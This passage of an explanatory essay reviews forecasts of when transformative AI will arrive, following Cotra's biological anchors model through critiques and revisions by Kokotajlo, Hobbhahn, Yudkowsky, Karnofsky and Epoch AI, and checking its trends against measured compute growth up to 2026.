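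Those figures are close to those of a lognormal as wide as Cotra's. With s = 4 and 80% of the probability below +12, the median is +8.6 and there is a 25% chance that +6 is enough. The choice between scaling the curve up and sliding it down matters most for the early years. On the rough trends, compute reaches +6 in about 2030. Scaling raises the probability for that year from 8% to 13%, while sliding raises it to about 25%.

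A forecaster can also give 25% to +6 while being less confident about +12. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the computing power of the brain, gave 65% to +12 and 25% to +6. A lognormal through both points has a median of +9.8 and s of 5.7 OOM. Its median is higher, but it is wide enough to still put 25% of the probability at or below +6.

### Where the removed probability should go

Three reviewers of the essay objected to the step from +12 to +6, because Kokotajlo's projects all used close to the full trillionfold increase. One reviewer compared them to a plan for achieving a goal with 10^12 dollars, which gives no reason to think that 10^6 dollars would be enough. Kokotajlo replied with the example of someone who doesn't know how much steel a local bridge will need and whose guesses run from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. If they learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons,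 they should drop the highest guesses and become more confident in all the others, including the lowest.

Another reviewer replied that this kind of rescaling (renormalising) is not always right, and gave an example with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Rescaling would give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. The correct answer is 50% each, because the two flips are independent, so the probability of scoring 1 stays at 50% and all of the probability removed from 3 goes to 2.

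Bayes' rule shows when rescaling works. For two possible requirements j and k and evidence e,

P(k | e) / P(j | e) = [P(k) / P(j)] × [P(e | k) / P(e | j)]

Rescaling leaves the ratio between j and k unchanged, so it is correct only when the evidence is equally likely under both. In the coin game, the second coin comes up heads half the time when the score is 1 and always when it is 2.

For AI, the reviewer worried that a very low requirement might depend on an unexpected discovery. Evidence that straightforward scaling works by +12 would then not affect how likely that discovery is. It could rule out requirements above +12 while barely changing the probability of +4, with most of the freed probability going to the range just below +12. The reviewer expected the right answer to be somewhere between full rescaling and no change at the low end, but did not claim to know where.

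Kokotajlo pointed out that the coin evidence also eliminates half of the ways to score 1. For the analogy to hold, his essay would also have to count against some of the low-compute possibilities, and he saw no reason why it should, since it did not discuss them. He added that the case for +12 is nearly as strong for +11 and only a little weaker for +10. Such evidence also removes probability from the upper part of the range below +12, which should raise the low end relative to the middle.

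The two sides were partly arguing about different evidence. If a forecaster learns only that 12 OOM is enough, that fact is certain under every requirement of 12 OOM or less, so rescaling is exactly right. If the forecaster learns something more specific, such as that large neural networks keep improving when researchers scale them up, the likelihood of that evidence can differ between those requirements, and the reviewer's objection applies. Kokotajlo's projects mostly provide the more specific kind of evidence, so his arithmetic is a reasonable default but does not settle how much the early probabilities should rise.

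His second argument doesn't depend on how the update works. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of +12 being enough but only a 20% chance of +6 being enough must put 60% between them. He called that overconfident, since there seems to be no reason to think +11 so much more likely to be the answer than +13.

This objection is weaker than it looks against the 20% figure, because a lognormal with a median of +9 and s of 3.6 OOM gives 20% by +6 and 80% by +12, and is only slightly narrower than Cotra's early probabilities imply. The objection is stronger against a forecast that combines 80% by +12 with her original 8% by +6. That forecast needs s of about 2.7 OOM, which is narrower than the spread she allowed within one of her neural network hypotheses.

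### Trends projected as single values

Cotra's model uses only point estimates for the other half of the comparison, affordable compute. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that this makes the forecast overconfident. Nobody knows how fast prices will fall or algorithms will improve over several decades, so he thought both rates should be distributions that change over time.

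The toy example shows where this matters. Suppose the growth rate of effective compute is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 OOM a year, a standard deviation of 0.1 and no connection to the requirement. After t years, the combined standard deviation is

√(s² + (0.1t)²)

With s = 3, the probability of TAI within 5 years rises from 12.2% to 12.5%, and the probability within 20 years falls from 91% to 87%. The median stays at 12 years. If the standard deviation of the growth rate is 0.2 instead, the 20-year probability falls to 79%. Hobbhahn was right that the model is too narrow, but the uncertainty it leaves out grows with time and hardly affects the next few years.

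The central values of the trends have a larger effect on the median. Hobbhahn changed several of them, along with the weights on the hypotheses, and reran the model. He produced a best guess, an aggressive version, and an "independent impression" that adds considerations from outside the model, such as wars and economic crises:

| | Cotra | Best guess | Independent impression | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
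| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's (OOM) | +1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 | before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 | 2038 |

In his best guess, he lowered the model's computation relative to the brain's by 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), which probably had the largest effect of his changes. He reasoned that people learn from little data and cannot learn in parallel, so a brain may have to be larger than an AI model of equal ability. In the neural network hypotheses, training compute varies with the 1.8th power of this input, so the requirement falls by about 2.7 OOM. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which adds about 1.4 OOM of effective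 compute by 2036. Finally, he cut the weight on the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3% and on the genome hypothesis from 10% to 1%.

His best guess spans 27 years between the 10th and 75th percentiles, compared with 53 in Cotra's version, even though he thought her model was too confident. The range is narrower because effective compute grows faster, so it rises by the same number of orders of magnitude in fewer years. He used his judgement to widen his independent impression to compensate for the fixed trends, but it still spans only 30 years.

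Kokotajlo had tried a similar change to compute prices alone. Cotra assumes that prices halve every 2.5 years, a slower fall than under Moore's law, the long-run trend in computing hardware. Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance that the older, faster trend would continue. When he entered it in Cotra's spreadsheet as a certainty, the median forecast date moved only to about 2045.

Hobbhahn had expected hardware progress to slow down, and this was the only one of his disagreements that pushed his dates later. He withdrew it in December 2023, after finding that hardware had improved faster than Moore's law once he counted the specialised circuits and low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use. By then his median was 2030 or earlier, and he thought even his aggressive version was too slow.

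## Objections, replacements and the record, 2021 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn changed the numbers in Cotra's model but kept its structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected to the structure itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is an imagined dialogue with several generations of people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

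### Ignorance about brains and ignorance about AI

Yudkowsky said the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he thought they had no usable graph of the second, knew almost nothing about the third, and would not learn either from biology.

His main example was energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently. He thought comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about either side, and that this ignorance doesn't make the comparison valid.

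The point can be put in terms of correlation. Let B be the logarithm of the brain's computation and R the logarithm of the compute requirement. If a forecaster's beliefs about the two are jointly normal, learning that B equals b moves the expected value of R to

E[R | b] = m_R + ρ (s_R/s_B)(b − m_B)

where m and s are the means and standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Yudkowsky's claim amounts to saying that ρ is close to zero. The brain figure then leaves R where it was, and a forecaster has no reason to centre a distribution on it.

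One character in the dialogue proposes handling such doubts by widening the interval around an old estimate of evolution's computation, 10^43 operations, without moving its centre. Yudkowsky objected that errors in that estimate were never equally likely in both directions. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, and these methods are rarely lost, so an estimate based on the crudest known method is probably too high. Widening the interval raises the probabilities for the early years, as in the toy example above, but does not change the median date.

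He also checked Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against history. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result only every few years, a team using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He found that absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks of more than a few layers.

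The dialogue includes a good objection to Yudkowsky's argument: how can the biological estimate be both uninformative and predictably too high? Yudkowsky conceded "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He said that the method provides very little information about the date, and that his own, independent view of AI progress pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's.

### Karnofsky's reply

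Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed that nobody was likely to build TAI in the way the anchors assume, but he valued them as a way to bound timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that if a brute-force method would work and developers can afford it by some year, they will probably have TAI by then, through that method or a cheaper one. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks with very long horizons by 2060, and to repeat all the computation in the history of animal life by 2100.

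He turned this into probabilities, each with a range outside which he would find it hard to see where someone was coming from:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

An upper bound on the compute requirement supports only the lower end of each range. It can show that TAI by 2060 is at least fairly likely, but not that TAI by 2036 is unlikely, because a method that needs less compute might exist. Karnofsky bases his 50% ceiling for 2036 on other grounds, such as the time needed to assemble training data and the lack of any particular reason to expect a new approach within 15 years.

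Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quoted passages in which Cotra had made the same argument. She wrote that her probabilities should in principle be underestimates, since they covered only one path among many, but she treated them as a "rough central estimate" because she thought other distortions pushed the opposite way. Cotra had therefore used the median in the way Yudkowsky attacked, though with more reservations than his dialogue suggests.

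Yudkowsky and Karnofsky still disagreed about whether the brute-force method would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. He also accepted that people who expect TAI soon on grounds unrelated to biology have no reason to change their minds because of the report.

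### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to bound the training compute required without relying on biological comparisons. They asked how much compute it would take to train a model that imitates human work so well that a trained expert cannot tell the difference. Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach and built a forecast on it.

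The starting point is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = L0 + a/P^u + b/T^v

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training data. The central estimates of the exponents are u = 0.34 and v = 0.28. L0 is the loss even a perfect model would have, because human text is partly unpredictable.

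The excess loss, L − L0, measures how much the model's text differs from human text per token. An ideal judge gathers evidence at that rate, so halving the excess doubles the text the judge must read to tell them apart. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* defines k-performance as the length, k, up to which a trained judge cannot tell the model's output from a person's.

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the task, since a model that could write them as well as scientists do would probably be transformative. It gave k a lognormal distribution with 80% of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens and a median of about 21,000. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would, and Epoch AI gave the ratio, which it called the "slowdown factor", a lognormal distribution with a median of 53 and a 70% range from about 10 to 290.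 Both distributions came from polls of its own staff.

Dividing k by the slowdown factor gives the length of text that an ideal judge would need. The ratio of two independent lognormals is also lognormal, here with a median of about 400 tokens and

s = √(0.80² + 0.71²) = 1.07 OOM

The next step magnifies this modest spread. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss falls as compute to the power uv/(u + v), or about 0.15. Compute therefore grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length, and 1.07 OOM of uncertainty about the length becomes about 7 OOM of uncertainty about compute. Uncertainty in the exponents adds more. The 70% range for the slowdown factor alone covers nearly 10 OOM of compute, and Epoch AI called this factor perhaps the most subjective of its inputs. The method doesn't use comparisons with brains or evolution, but it still depends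 heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

The result is a soft upper bound, because a model could automate research without imitating researchers closely enough to fool a judge. Epoch AI wanted a central estimate, so it moved the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP:

log C_new = 25 + (5/7)(log C − 25)

A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and 10^39 becomes 10^35. The spread shrinks by the same factor of 5/7, from 7 orders of magnitude to 5. Epoch AI gave no derivation of this factor. It judged that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep learning remained the dominant approach.

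It made another adjustment because the largest training run by 2023 had used about 10^25 FLOP without producing TAI. Where Cotra had scaled down her densities at low compute, Epoch AI assumed that TAI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the compute in use. If R is the amount of compute at which the expected rate is one arrival a year, the rate at x FLOP is (x/R)^0.3, and the probability of seeing no TAI is

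exp(−Σ t_i (x_i/R)^0.3)

where t_i is the number of years spent at x_i FLOP. Epoch AI entered 8 years at 10^17 FLOP, 2 years at 10^23 and 1 year at 10^25. The probability of no TAI is then about 0.2% if R is 10^23, 22% if it is 10^25, 68% if it is 10^27 and 95% if it is 10^30. Multiplying the prior by these values removes most of the probability from low requirements and hardly affects the high ones.

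Epoch AI also gave distributions to the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, which Hobbhahn had criticised Cotra for leaving as single values. One of these distributions is a lognormal over the total number of orders of magnitude by which algorithms could improve after 2023, with a median of 5.2 and an 80% range from about 2 to 12. That range runs from about a hundredfold to a trillionfold improvement in efficiency.

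With inputs revised in October 2023, the model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. The probability is 57% by 2030 and 91% by 2100. Epoch AI described these figures as the output of extrapolated trends, not as its staff's overall view.

### How fast effective compute grew

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's later GATE model both determined the training compute requirement as Cotra had, but also included the speed-up from AI automating AI research. Davidson's version moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

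By 2025 there was enough data to check the trends. John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the comparison to Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026:

| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
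| The same, in OOM a year | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Years to cross 12 OOM | 22 | 12 |

Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, but algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The assumed 3.6 may be too favourable to Cotra. Her trends after 2025, described above, come to 0.39 OOM a year, a factor of about 2.5. At that rate, 12 OOM would take 31 years.

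Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 times a year, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks they can target directly. That adjustment explains just under a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic growth, and the rest came from relying on AlexNet. Alexander reported later research showing that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

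When Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured growth rates, the median moved to 2030. A simpler calculation gives a similar date. If effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches Cotra's median requirement of 10^35 FLOP in about 2032.

The same growth rate puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 10^29.2 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is about 10^26.3 FLOP of actual arithmetic multiplied by an algorithmic gain of about 730. Epoch AI's figure of about 10^25 FLOP for 2023 supports the arithmetic estimate, since the trend gives slightly less for that year, 10^24.7. The algorithmic gain is less certain because such gains differ so much between tasks.

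Spending does not appear to be slowing. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include more than training, so they cannot confirm the figure of 10^29.2.

On the rough version of Cotra's trends, effective compute would not have reached that level until 2030, and her model gave an 8% chance that it would be enough for TAI. A forecaster who concludes that it was not enough should remove that 8% and rescale the rest of the distribution. For a lognormal with s = 4 OOM, this raises the median requirement by about 0.4 OOM, or five months of growth at the measured rate. The faster trend brings the median date forward by more than a decade, so it changes the forecast far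 more than the absence of TAI so far.

Hobbhahn's proposal to put a distribution on the growth rate would have helped only if that distribution had been wide. If a forecaster expected 0.56 OOM a year, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.24 for the measured 1.03 to fall two standard deviations above the mean. Both standard deviations tried in the toy example were smaller.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, and Alexander wrote in 2026 that it was "probably even shorter now". Other forecasters had erred further in the same direction. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, made predictions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute entered these predictions into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of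 the predictions were already wrong by 2023, although they were made two years after Cotra's.

### The dispute in 2026

Alexander concluded that Cotra's framework had held up well apart from one badly estimated input. He argued that her stranger anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out, so the average is close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The medians support this argument, since the medium-horizon hypothesis has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, only half an order of magnitude below that of the whole mixture. The lower tails are also similar. If the medium-horizon hypothesis has a spread of 4 orders of magnitude, it gives a 9% chance that 10^29.2 FLOP is enough, compared with 8% for the mixture.

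One critic replied that averaging had hidden a faulty way of generating estimates. Averaging reduces noise when several sound methods measure the same thing, and it is reasonable when a forecaster doesn't know which of several sound hypotheses is true. It cannot help if the process that produced the hypotheses is unsound. The critic imagined an economist whose central growth forecast is sensible, but whose 10th percentile assumes the Second Coming and whose 90th assumes a gift of alien technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would still have good reason to distrust the central forecast. The critic saw an evolution anchor made up mostly of nematode computation as a similar reason for distrust.

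This is a reason to check the central hypothesis separately, not evidence that it is wrong. Part of it has already been roughly tested. Alexander noted that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a day. He took this to rule out the short-horizon hypothesis and thought that none of Cotra's three horizon classes matched what AGI would need. But the comparison is only suggestive, because a model can chain short steps together, so the length of a task it can complete is not the same as its horizon length, H.

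The two sides also disagreed about whether the change of approach Yudkowsky expected had happened. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander considered this too small to count as a new paradigm and noted that scaling laws had mostly held, contrary to Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT. The critic thought it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Longer computation before answering also exposes a limit of the original question, since a distribution over training compute leaves out the computation a model does after training.

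David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had drawn on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to convert the brain's computation into a machine's. These comparisons suggested that machines would be about 2.5 OOM worse, give or take 1, although she used a smaller adjustment of 1 OOM for the size of the model. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

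Cotra's model needs a compute requirement specific to 2020, because it counts algorithmic progress from that year. Over 20 years, progress at her assumed rate would lower the requirement by about 2.4 OOM, and progress at the measured rate would lower it by 9.5. A fixed adjustment could be too high or too low by that much, depending on the year it fits. Repeating the forecast in 2026 with the same requirement would also omit six years of algorithmic progress, about 2.9 OOM, and wrongly push the forecast date back by nearly three years.

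The objection does not apply to Cotra's estimates of how much data a model needs, because she based them on the neural networks of 2020. But an error of 2.4 OOM in the computation a model does per second would change the training requirement by more than 4 OOM, because that computation enters the neural network hypotheses with a combined exponent of 1.8.
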